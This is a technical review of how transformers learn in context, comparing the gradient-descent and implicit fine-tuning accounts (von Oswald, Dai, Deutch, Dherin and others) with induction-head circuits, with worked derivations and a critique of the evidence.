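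*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) adds noise to the outputs and assumes inputs with equal variance in every direction. It proves that every global minimiser implements one plain gradient step from zero, with a single optimal step size. This is a stronger result than showing that one minimiser does so.

Their proof also connects the two main accounts of in-context learning, gradient descent and Bayesian inference. Up to a constant, the training loss equals the average squared distance between the layer's implied weights and the ridge solution, which is the Bayesian posterior mean. The layer can't compute that solution, because ridge regression needs the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I and the layer only adds up products of the data. One gradient step is the closest the layer can get, so it minimizes the training loss.

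Mahankali and colleagues also analyzed nonlinear targets, such as the outputs of random neural networks, and found that the optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain why more precisely. They show that linear attention picks up only the linear component of such a target, and the rest acts as extra noise. The layer's behavior therefore depends heavily on what it can compute.

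Knowing the optimum doesn't guarantee that training reaches it, since the loss is not convex. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that an idealised form of training does. Their result covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on unlimited noiseless prompts and from a particular kind of small initialisation. The layer converges to a global minimum and predicts

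ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ_i y_i x_i, where Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (1/N) tr(Λ) I

Here N is the length of the training prompts, M is the length of the test prompt, Λ is the covariance of the training inputs, and tr(Λ) is the sum of their variances. This is the same preconditioned step that Ahn and colleagues found.

The formula also shows how the layer fails. Γ comes from the training distribution and does not change with the prompt. If the test inputs are all twice as large as in training, a long prompt gives a prediction about four times too large, while least squares would still get the right answer. Some error also remains however long the test prompt is, because training tuned Γ for prompts of length N.

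### The starting weight

All three papers centre the hidden weights on zero. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) centres them on some other vector w*. (The first author is Shifeng Xie, not the Xie of the Bayesian theorem.) If slopes in the training tasks average 5, a good learner should guess 5 before it has any examples, and gradient descent should start there.

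Linear attention could not do this with the usual input format, which puts a 0 in the query's y-entry. With 10 input dimensions (d = 10) and 10 examples, its loss stayed above that of one gradient step from w*, and the gap grew roughly in proportion to the squared length of w*. Adding attention heads helped, but the gap remained with 11 heads. Shifeng Xie and colleagues prove that using more than d + 1 heads cannot reduce the best achievable loss any further. They credit Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) with the earlier finding that a nonzero mean causes such a gap.

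They then replaced the initial guess of 0 with a trainable one, w·x_query, which adds one vector of parameters. With this change, a single head again matched one step of gradient descent.

This is a fairly narrow limit on the claim that linear attention equals gradient descent. The layer can still compute the step, but it lacks the right starting weight. The original construction requires an entry of −w₀·x_query, and the usual format satisfies that only when w₀ is zero. In a full transformer, an earlier layer could write the initial guess into the query's position, since w* is the same for every task. In Bayesian terms, the mean of the prior enters the computation through the starting weight.

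Shifeng Xie and colleagues also added a small model's initial guesses to the prompts of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The guesses reduced the models' errors in rating how similar two sentences are. This is little evidence about whether the models use gradient descent, because almost any method could use the extra information in the guesses.

### Deeper networks and GD++

One can stack K copies of the construction to get K steps of gradient descent. When von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention networks with several layers, however, the networks generally outperformed K steps of plain gradient descent, and their sensitivities no longer lined up with it. The researchers found a better match in a variant they call GD++. At each layer it takes a gradient step on the targets and also transforms every input, including the query:

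x_j ← (I − γXᵀX) x_j

The same attention layer can do both if its values contain x_i as well as the error and its projection matrix multiplies the x_i part by −γ.

The transformation helps because plain gradient descent is slow when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. The step size has to be small enough for the direction with the most variation, so progress in the other directions is slow. Suppose XᵀX has eigenvalues 7 and 1, meaning the examples vary seven times as much along one direction as along the other. The transformation turns an eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.099, the 7 becomes 0.66 and the 1 becomes 0.81, so the ratio of the larger to the smaller falls from 7 to about 1.2. Later gradient steps can then make similar progress in both directions. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the transformation resembles a heavily shortened series for a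 matrix inverse, which relates GD++ to second-order methods such as Newton's.

They tested this first on a looped network, which applies one layer twice with the same weights. The value of γ read from the trained weights was 0.179 with 10 examples per prompt, 0.099 with 25, 0.056 with 50 and 0.029 with 100. The decline makes sense, since XᵀX grows as the prompt gets longer. The looped network matched GD++ almost perfectly in both its predictions and its sensitivities, and averaging its weights with the hand-built GD++ weights again left the loss unchanged.

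A five-layer network with different weights in each layer also aligned closely with GD++, but only after the researchers tuned a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The evidence is weaker for this network. Their simple rescaling no longer kept the loss from rising when they averaged the trained and hand-built weights, and the match deteriorated on inputs far outside the training range. They left finding a better correction to future work.

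### Softmax, separate tokens and curved functions

The match is also weaker with softmax attention. A single softmax layer with one head could not reach the loss of one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues explain this with the approximation exp(s) ≈ 1 + s for small scores s. Gradient descent needs the s term, but the constant 1 adds every value to the output regardless of the query. A second head can cancel the constant, since (1 + s) − (1 − s) = 2s.

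Two-headed layers learned something like this. The unwanted terms of the two heads had nearly opposite signs and cancelled when added. The second head greatly reduced the loss and improved the alignment with gradient descent, but matching gradient descent's loss remained difficult. Adding layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector, made the match worse.

The difference between softmax and linear attention may matter less for very long prompts. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention approaches linear attention as the prompt grows, and uses this to extend training results for linear attention to softmax attention on linear regression. Von Oswald and colleagues used prompts with 10 examples, which is far from that limit.

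Their construction also assumes that each vector already contains both an input and its output. In the format of Garg and colleagues, as in ordinary text, these arrive as separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on alternating inputs and outputs, and its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive only to the neighbouring token. They infer that the first layer copies each output next to its input and the second layer takes the gradient step. This copying would resemble that in induction heads, which other researchers propose as a mechanism for in-context learning. The experiment worked only with softmax in the first layer, and training took about ten times as long.

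Real tasks are rarely linear, but the feed-forward part of a transformer can turn each x_i into a list of features m(x_i), and the attention layer can then take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. To test this, the researchers used sine waves with random heights and phases and gave the network 10 points from each. A network with one feed-forward layer and one linear attention layer learned nearly the same functions as a control in which the last layer was an explicit gradient step. This small demonstration answers the objection that the mechanism can only fit linear functions.

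### The mesa-optimizer claim

Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that "trained Transformers become mesa-optimizers", a term they take from Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Training minimises the error on the query across many tasks, and the trained network then minimises a different quantity, the error on the examples in its prompt. They hypothesise that similar mechanisms produce in-context learning in language models, but they expect their findings to "only explain a limited part of a complex process".

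The label "gradient descent" is generous for a single layer, which performs a very small optimisation process: one update of fixed size, with no loop and no check on whether the error has fallen. The label fits looped networks better, because each pass through the layer works on the errors left by the previous pass.

These networks also had regression as their explicit training goal. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case a hidden matrix generates each vector s_{t+1} from the previous one, s_t, and every sequence has its own matrix. The hypothesis is that the network fits a matrix Φ to the sequence so far by minimising

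L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ_{t'<t} ‖s_{t'+1} − Φ s_{t'}‖²

and then predicts Φ s_t. Each consecutive pair of vectors serves as a training example.

Stacking the old construction no longer gives ordinary gradient descent here, because each position has access only to earlier positions and so has a different set of examples. The resulting algorithm is biased and probably slower. The follow-up therefore proposes a construction in which several layers gradually transform the inputs with an approximation to (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹, where the columns of S are the earlier vectors and λ controls a penalty on large weights. One gradient step after that gives approximately the ridge solution. This is still gradient-based optimisation, but most of the computation is now preconditioning, and the number of layers no longer corresponds to the number of gradient steps.

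The proposed algorithm needs each position to hold both the current vector and the previous one, but the input supplies only the current one. In the follow-up, von Oswald and colleagues checked for this by training probes on seven-layer softmax transformers. After training, a linear probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output. Vectors from further back were much harder to recover. When they hid part of the system's state, so that good predictions required a longer history, the probes could recover several earlier vectors.

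This is good evidence for the preparatory step, and it comes from networks with standard components. It is weaker evidence for gradient descent in particular, because any method that learns how one item follows from another has to bring consecutive items together.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that next-item training converges to such a mesa-optimizer under certain conditions on the data. They also prove that this mesa-optimizer recovers the true distribution only under a stronger condition on the data's moments (averages such as the variance). So a network can run the predicted algorithm and still fail to learn the sequence correctly.

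### How surprising is the match?

A sceptic can accept all the one-layer results and still find them unimpressive, because one layer of linear attention can do very little except take a gradient step. The algebra of Mahankali and colleagues makes it possible to say how little. They write the layer's prediction as

ŷ = uᵀ G M x_query, where G = Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ and e_i = (x_i, y_i)

The vector u and the matrix M contain everything that training can adjust. Each term in the prediction multiplies the query by two entries of the same example, so it contains no output y_i, one output or two. Terms with no output or with two stay the same if every y_i changes sign. The correct answer changes sign, so when the hidden weights are symmetric around zero, those terms can only add error. The terms with one output combine into

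ŷ = yᵀ X B x_query

for some matrix B, and that is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best B is a multiple of the identity. Training then has a single number left to choose, the step size.

When B is a multiple of the identity, the formula can also be read as kernel smoothing, because the layer sums the outputs y_i, each weighted by the similarity x_i·x_query. A first gradient step from zero doesn't compare predictions with targets, since the starting prediction is always 0. "One step of gradient descent" and "similarity-weighted sum" both describe the layer correctly, but the second assumes less.

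Von Oswald and colleagues discuss the kernel-smoothing interpretation themselves and argue that it comes from looking at only one layer. In a deeper network, the first layer subtracts its predictions from the targets and the second layer works with what remains, so it corrects the first layer's errors. A single similarity-weighted sum can't do that. This is their best argument, and it makes their case depend mostly on the deeper networks.

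Those are also the networks that plain gradient descent did not fit. The researchers introduced GD++ after seeing the mismatch and tuned its parameters to the task, so some other flexible family of algorithms might have fitted equally well. It also seems odd at first that a single layer would run plain gradient descent while deeper networks run something else.

The solution to the second puzzle is that the extra part of GD++ can't reduce a one-layer network's loss. That part transforms the inputs, which helps only later layers because the network's answer is read from the query's y-entry. As Ahn and colleagues note, the loss doesn't depend on how the last layer changes the inputs.

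The worry about free parameters is more serious, but describing these networks as gradient descent takes few of them. The looped network takes only two, a step size and γ, and the γ in its weights is close to the value that should, in theory, best even out the eigenvalues. The five-layer network takes ten, which is still few compared with its roughly 2,400 weights (four 11 × 11 matrices per layer).

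Ahn and colleagues also arrived at GD++ by analysing the training loss. For networks of any depth with a restricted pattern of weights, they prove that the loss has points of arbitrarily small slope at which the network runs a preconditioned form of GD++. When the inputs have equal variance in all directions, this is GD++ itself. They also trained three-layer networks with 5 inputs and 10 examples, and the weights converged to the predicted form while the loss approached zero. The theorem doesn't show that these points are the best possible, and the restriction on the weights rules out some alternatives in advance. But it makes it unlikely that GD++ is only a description fitted to trained networks after the fact.

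## The claim that language models fine-tune themselves while reading a prompt

Von Oswald and colleagues found gradient steps in small networks trained on regression. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar claim about pretrained language models, describing in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task by changing its weights. The paper claims that examples in a prompt affect the model much as a short round of this training would.

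Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that the regression studies concern the gradient of a small function, such as w·x, which has a simple formula. Dai and colleagues' claim instead concerns the gradient of the transformer itself, which involves every layer.

### A trained layer written as attention

The argument starts from an identity about ordinary training. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. One gradient step on a training input x_i adds e_i x_iᵀ to W. Here e_i is the error signal, which is minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. After a series of such steps from W₀, the layer computes

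(W₀ + Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ) x = W₀x + Σ_i e_i (x_i·x)

The last sum is linear attention, with the past inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. A layer updated by gradient descent therefore gives the same output as the original layer plus linear attention over the training data. The right-hand side is called the dual form.

In the earlier regression example, with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), one gradient step moved the weight from 0 to 2, which gave a prediction of 6 for x = 3. The error signals in that step are 0.4 and 0.8. The dual form reaches the same prediction without computing the new weight. It multiplies the query by each past input, which gives 3 and 6, and then weights these products by the error signals to get 0.4 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.

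In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) state the identity for the layers of modern networks and trace the mathematics to 1964 work by Aizerman and colleagues. They use it to identify which training examples a network draws on when it classifies a new input. They also note that a layer can be written as attention in more than one way, because different sets of keys and values can add up to the same matrix.

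### Running the identity backwards

Dai and colleagues start from attention and work back to a weight change. They drop the softmax and the scaling factor, then split the attention sum into the tokens of the examples and the tokens of the question. With keys k_i and values v_i for the example tokens, the output for a query vector q is

W_ZSL q + Σ_i v_i (k_i·q) = (W_ZSL + ΔW) q, where ΔW = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

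W_ZSL is the part that comes from the question's own tokens. ZSL stands for zero-shot learning, which means answering without examples. The values v_i take the place of the error signals in the dual form, so Dai and colleagues call them "meta-gradients". On their account, the model produces these meta-gradients as it reads the examples and applies them through attention.

The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it holds for any values. Even in a network with random weights, the products of keys and values add up to a matrix ΔW. In real training, e_i comes from a loss, so it is zero when the layer's output is already right and reverses direction when the error does. The derivation doesn't give v_i either property. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, v_i has both, because the weights make each value equal to a prediction error. To show that a language model's values are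 gradients, one would need to find a loss that they reduce, and the identity doesn't supply one.

In-context learning differs from fine-tuning in two further ways. W_ZSL plays the role of the initial weights, but it is made of activations from the question, so it changes with every question, whereas fine-tuning changes the stored matrices that produce keys and values. The softmax also makes all the attention weights sum to one, so adding examples reduces the weight on the question's own tokens. A separate added term can't represent that reduction. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex than their relaxed version.

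### What Dai and colleagues measured

The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on experiments. Dai and colleagues used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification datasets. Four are for classifying sentiment or subjectivity, one is for sorting news by topic, and one (CB) is for judging whether one statement follows from another. Each prompt contained up to 32 examples.

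Dai and colleagues made the fine-tuning as similar to prompting as they could. It changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, and it used the same examples in the same order and format, with one gradient step per example. They list the shared examples, their order and the focus on attention among the properties that prompting and fine-tuning have in common. But they built these similarities into the fine-tuning, so the similarities are not evidence about how prompting works.

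The evidence comes from four measures:

- Recall of fine-tuning's corrections takes the questions that the model gets wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. It is the share of these that the prompted model also gets right.
- Update similarity compares how prompting and fine-tuning change the attention output at the last token of the question. It is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, averaged over layers, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.
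- Attention-map similarity is the cosine between the attention scores that the prompted and fine-tuned models give to the question's own tokens.
- A rank correlation compares which example tokens matter most in each case. For fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues calculate this from the dot products between the question's query vector and those of the training tokens.

| Measure (average over six datasets) | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
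|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of fine-tuning's corrections | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Update similarity | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random updates |
| Attention-map similarity | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

A model that answers most questions correctly will also get most of fine-tuning's corrections right, so the high recall figures are less impressive than they look. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the smaller model with a prompt correctly answered 92.7% of all questions and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. On some other datasets, recall was higher than overall accuracy. On CB, accuracy was 57.1% and recall was 87.5%, although CB has only 56 test questions.

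An update similarity of about 0.2 is well above chance for long random vectors, but it corresponds to an angle of nearly 80 degrees. Random updates are also a weak baseline, because prompting and fine-tuning both improve the model's answers on the same task. Two useful changes may well resemble each other more than either resembles noise, even if different mechanisms produce them.

Prompting was also roughly twice as effective as fine-tuning on the same examples, improving accuracy by about 20 points. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model's accuracy was 55.4% without examples, 64.2% after fine-tuning and 75.5% with a prompt. For the larger model, the figures were 54.4%, 67.5% and 76.5%. If prompting is a form of fine-tuning, it is much more effective than the kind Dai and colleagues tested. On one dataset, they had to search more finely for a learning rate at which fine-tuning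 improved the smaller model's accuracy at all.

Dai and colleagues offer another argument based on momentum, which often improves gradient descent by carrying over part of the earlier gradients into each step. By analogy, they added a decaying sum of past values to each attention output. They trained two 350-million-parameter models, one with the addition and one without, and the addition raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. This result is useful, but it can be explained without the analogy. As they note, the change makes attention favour recent tokens, which other researchers had already found to help language models.

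### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a better baseline, the same network before training. An untrained network can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. Update similarity averaged 0.086 for the pretrained model and 0.088 for the untrained one over five of the datasets. An untrained network given the pretrained model's embeddings and normalisation layers scored 0.124.

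This result is the most damaging to the claim because the similarity that Dai and colleagues found may arise from both procedures passing the same examples through the same matrices, which would happen in a random network too. The result is less clear for attention maps. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes that prompting and fine-tuning make to the attention scores, and the average similarity was 0.22 in the pretrained model and 0.15 in the untrained one. Most of that gap comes from one dataset, SST5, where the similarities were 0.31 and 0.05.

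The scores in this reanalysis are lower partly because Deutch and colleagues corrected a flaw in the original measure of update similarity. Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the zero-shot output, and this can make unrelated updates look similar. Let z be the zero-shot output, and let r and r′ be two random updates, each with squared length 3‖z‖². Long random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to z, so z + r and z + r′ both have length 2‖z‖. Scaling and then subtracting gives

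(z + r) / (2‖z‖) − z / ‖z‖ = (r − z) / (2‖z‖)

for the first update, and the same with r′ for the second. Both results contain −z, and the cosine between them is ‖z‖² / (2‖z‖ · 2‖z‖) = 1/4. The cosine between r and r′ themselves is about zero. Two random updates can therefore score higher than the averages that Dai and colleagues reported. With the original scaling, Deutch and colleagues got an average of 0.187 for the pretrained model, almost exactly the published figure. Without it, the average fell to 0.102.

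### Information from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also explain why prompting could not reproduce ordinary fine-tuning exactly. A transformer computes its layers in order, so a prompt can affect layer 5 only through what layers 1 to 5 compute. Fine-tuning first runs the whole network, then measures the error at the end and passes it back through every layer. The change to layer 5 therefore depends on later layers, which have not yet run when a prompted model computes layer 5.

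They designed a variant of fine-tuning without this mismatch. It converts the output of each layer directly into a prediction of the next token, using the model's own final conversion step, and updates that layer alone to improve the prediction. They then compared both kinds of fine-tuning with prompting:

| Similarity to prompting (average over six datasets) | Ordinary | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
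| Updates, with the original scaling | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Updates, without scaling | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention maps | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Changes in attention maps | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The layer-by-layer variant does better on three of the four measures. The exception compares whole attention maps, so it penalises any method that moves far from the original model, even in the right direction. The variant also clearly beats the untrained networks on changes in attention maps, but its lead on updates is usually small.

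These gains make a looser version of the claim somewhat more plausible, but the similarities are still low. Deutch and colleagues warn that the variant also has larger gradients, which could raise the scores for reasons unrelated to the order of the layers. Their tests also cover only the case where every layer takes a gradient step on its own weights, so they don't rule out gradient descent in only some layers or on a smaller internal model. Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) showed that a transformer could train a smaller transformer within its forward pass, but Deutch and colleagues know of no sign that real models do this.

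Shen and colleagues also object that the order of the examples affects prompting but not gradient descent on all examples at once. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem because they train on one example at a time.

### An exact identity for the feed-forward layer

Dai and colleagues had to remove the softmax to turn attention into a weight change. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) found an identity that needs no such approximation. It puts the weight change in the feed-forward network after attention.

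Let a be the attention output at the question's last token without the examples, and a_C the output with them. The feed-forward network starts by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. To reproduce the effect of the examples without showing them, one needs a change ΔW such that (W + ΔW)a = W a_C. As long as a is not zero, this one works:

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), because aᵀa = ‖a‖², and adding Wa gives W a_C. The feed-forward network then receives the same numbers as before and produces the same output. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column vector times a row vector. Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest of the many changes that would work, measured by the sum of its squared entries. In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward network through the residual stream, so matching the full output also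 requires adding a_C − a to the network's final bias.

They checked the identity on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended it to current language model designs, including Gemma, Llama and mixture-of-experts models. In one test, Gemma 3 1B had to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. The patched model, which never received the prompt, chose the same token as the original at every step when the arithmetic was precise enough.

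These matches follow from algebra, so they test numerical precision rather than a theory of learning. The identity holds for any prompt, for untrained weights, and for other networks, such as recurrent ones, that can read a context before a feed-forward layer. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" and describe the equivalent computation as one "never performed on the hardware". In this report's terms, they prove a functional equivalence and make no mechanistic claim. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise caution that the identity doesn't imply that the transformer executes this learning algorithm.

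*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every layer after the first and to every token in the prompt. Its general formula is the one above with a and a_C replaced by any two inputs to the feed-forward network, provided the first is not zero, so the identity is not specific to context. The same algebra can give a weight change that turns the output for one word into the output for an unrelated word, but it would be odd to say that the network had learned the second word from the first.

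### Gradient descent by definition

Dherin and colleagues also express the weight changes as gradient descent. If the examples arrive one token at a time, each new token changes ΔW a little, and each change equals a gradient step on a loss that is linear in the weights. The slope of that loss is defined from the change itself.

Any sequence of numbers can be described as gradient descent if each step can have its own loss. For example, if Tuesday is 3 degrees warmer than Monday, we can define Tuesday's loss as −3 times the temperature, and one gradient step of size 1 raises the temperature by 3 degrees. Dherin and colleagues make this point in a remark on their own result. They say the substance of the result is in the structure of each step, which measures how much one more token changes the attention output.

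They give three further arguments that the changes amount to real learning. The first is a construction, similar to that of von Oswald and colleagues, in which linear attention and suitable weights make the implicit change equal to one step of gradient descent on a least-squares loss. This shows that a transformer could compute such a step.

The second is an experiment with a transformer pretrained on linear regression. They fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the examples from a prompt and compared the resulting weight changes with the implicit ones. Both sets of changes lowered the test error similarly, and their directions were closely aligned. The alignment is better evidence than the identity because algebra doesn't guarantee it. But the results of Deutch and colleagues show why such a test needs an untrained network for comparison.

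For the third, they replaced attention with a recurrent layer. With attention, each additional example changed the implicit weights less and less, while with the recurrent layer the changes never settled. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. A simpler explanation for the shrinking changes is that softmax attention takes a weighted average, and one more item usually moves an average less when there are already many. Their suggestion also fits poorly with the GINC experiments of Xie and colleagues, in which an LSTM, a recurrent network, did better than the transformers.

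### A new change for every question

The weight change ΔW contains both a and a_C, and both depend on the question. Suppose W is the identity matrix and the examples move the attention output to (1, 1) for each of two questions. Without the examples, the first question gives (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 1). The formula yields

- ΔW₁ = [0, 0; 1, 0] for the first question
- ΔW₂ = [0, 1; 0, 0] for the second

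Applying ΔW₁ to the second question leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the change that makes the model act as if it had read the examples on one question has no effect on the other. This follows from choosing the smallest possible change, which doesn't affect inputs perpendicular to a.

Fine-tuning produces one set of weights from the examples and uses it for every later question, whereas the identity requires a different weight change for each question and each token of the answer. Calculating that change also requires a_C, the attention output after the model has read the examples. By then, attention has already extracted whatever it will from them. The formula rewrites the result as a weight change, but it doesn't explain how attention got from the examples to a_C, which a theory of in-context learning has to explain.

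With linear attention, a single change to the model can reproduce the examples' effect exactly for every question. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, do this by adding a stored matrix equal to the examples' sum of keys times values. They show that the change generally can't be made in the existing attention weights, because an input of all zeros gives an output of zero whatever those weights are, while the examples would normally contribute something to the sum of keys times values. With the softmax attention of GPT-2, the same method is only approximate.

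Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to Chen and colleagues' work because it fits the context into existing feed-forward weights. But Chen and colleagues were looking for one weight change that works for every question, which the theorem doesn't provide. Dherin and colleagues accept that, in general, no single fixed change can represent a context exactly.

### Reusable patches

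An approximate fixed change is still possible. In the two-question example, ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ works for both questions. With more questions than dimensions, usually no matrix works exactly for all of them, but one can look for the matrix with the smallest average error. Dherin and colleagues did this for a one-layer regression transformer, using up to 100 questions for each context. The matrix worked better on new questions when they used more questions to find it.

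Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied the method to Gemma 3 1B. They ran the model with and without an instruction on a set of examples, then fitted fixed changes to each layer that reduced the difference. The patched model then had to do the task without the instruction:

| Task | Original model with instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
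| Add a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate from French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recall from a new 8-entry dictionary | 100% | 99% |
| Recall from a new 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

A fixed weight change can evidently reproduce much of the effect of some prompts, and for addition it reproduces all of the effect that the test measures. The capitals task shows that this is not always true. Accuracy on the dictionaries also fell considerably when the question was worded differently from those used to fit the patch. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, a common problem in ordinary training.

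The successes don't show that the model makes such a patch when it reads a prompt. Mazzawi and colleagues calculated the patches outside the model, using many runs in which it had the instruction. The identity also doesn't determine a single patch. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that in theory the last layer alone could absorb the entire context. They chose small changes spread over all the layers because these are easier to interpret and numerically more stable.

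Researchers in 2026 have mostly used the identity as a tool. *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026) treats each prompt edit as an input-dependent weight change, which allows a bound on how much successive edits alter a model's behaviour. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists the implicit update, Bayesian inference and gradient descent among the current explanations of in-context learning. It also describes In-Context Compilation, a method by Merzin and colleagues (2026) that uses a formula to write a context's effect on the activations into the weights. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) instead trains changes to the attention weights to replace the examples in a prompt. The size and effective rank of these changes follow different patterns across the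 layers, and the patterns vary between models.

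## The case for other mechanisms

Rewriting the effect of a prompt as a weight change doesn't explain how attention extracts anything useful from the examples. Other researchers start with that question. They search trained models for the attention heads that matter, then disable those heads or move their outputs into other prompts. They have found several circuits, small groups of components that do an identifiable job together. On this view, the circuits explain in-context learning better than any textbook algorithm.

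### Induction heads

An induction head completes repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes that these heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large language models.

Take the sequence "red fox saw red". The circuit uses two heads in different layers:

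1. In the earlier layer, a head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 2 now holds "fox, preceded by red", position 3 holds "saw, preceded by fox", and position 4 holds "red, preceded by saw".
2. In the later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, "red". It computes its keys from the "preceded by" information, so only position 2 matches.
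3. The head puts most of its attention on position 2 and copies "fox" from there, which makes "fox" the likely next token.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by running a model on a repeated random sequence. They check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and whether the head raises the probability of predicting that token next.

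They also use "in-context learning" in a looser sense, to mean that loss is lower later in a text. They measure this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, which later work calls the token-loss difference. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, the difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, and a difference of 0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed no such jump and did not form induction heads.

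The models' new mistakes also fit the theory. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became better at completing "Dursleys" during this window but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Something else could have formed at the same time, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the models might have learned to combine heads across layers in general, which would support many mechanisms besides induction. Two interventions make the causal case stronger. One was to let each head mix the previous position's key into the current one:

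k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}, with a trainable s between 0 and 1

This gives even a single layer the information induction needs about which token came before each one. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

The other intervention was ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring the effect on the model. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of the token-loss difference. The evidence is less clear for small models with feed-forward layers. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their largest models, so their argument for those relies mainly on correlation and analogy.

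*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar link in a small transformer trained to choose the right label from examples. The loss suddenly fell to nearly zero as induction circuits formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the second-layer heads were responsible for the accuracy.

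Literal copying can't translate "chien" into "dog" if "dog" is not in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggest that induction heads in large models also match tokens that are similar but not identical. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found that some heads that passed the random-sequence test also did more abstract matching. One prompt contained lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. This is roughly a nearest-neighbour method, which answers a new case by finding similar old ones. The evidence comes from a few hand-picked heads, so it shows only that the idea is plausible.

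### Copying as a gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of learning by gradient descent. For literal copying, the algebra supports them. Represent each token by a vector x with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and fit a matrix W that predicts each token from the one before it, with loss ½ Σ ‖W x_i − x_{i+1}‖². One gradient step of size η from W = 0 gives the prediction

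W x_t = η Σ_{i<t} x_{i+1} (x_i·x_t)

The dot product is 1 where an earlier token equals the current one and 0 everywhere else. The sum therefore counts the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. For "red fox saw red", it gives η times the vector for "fox", the token the induction head also predicts.

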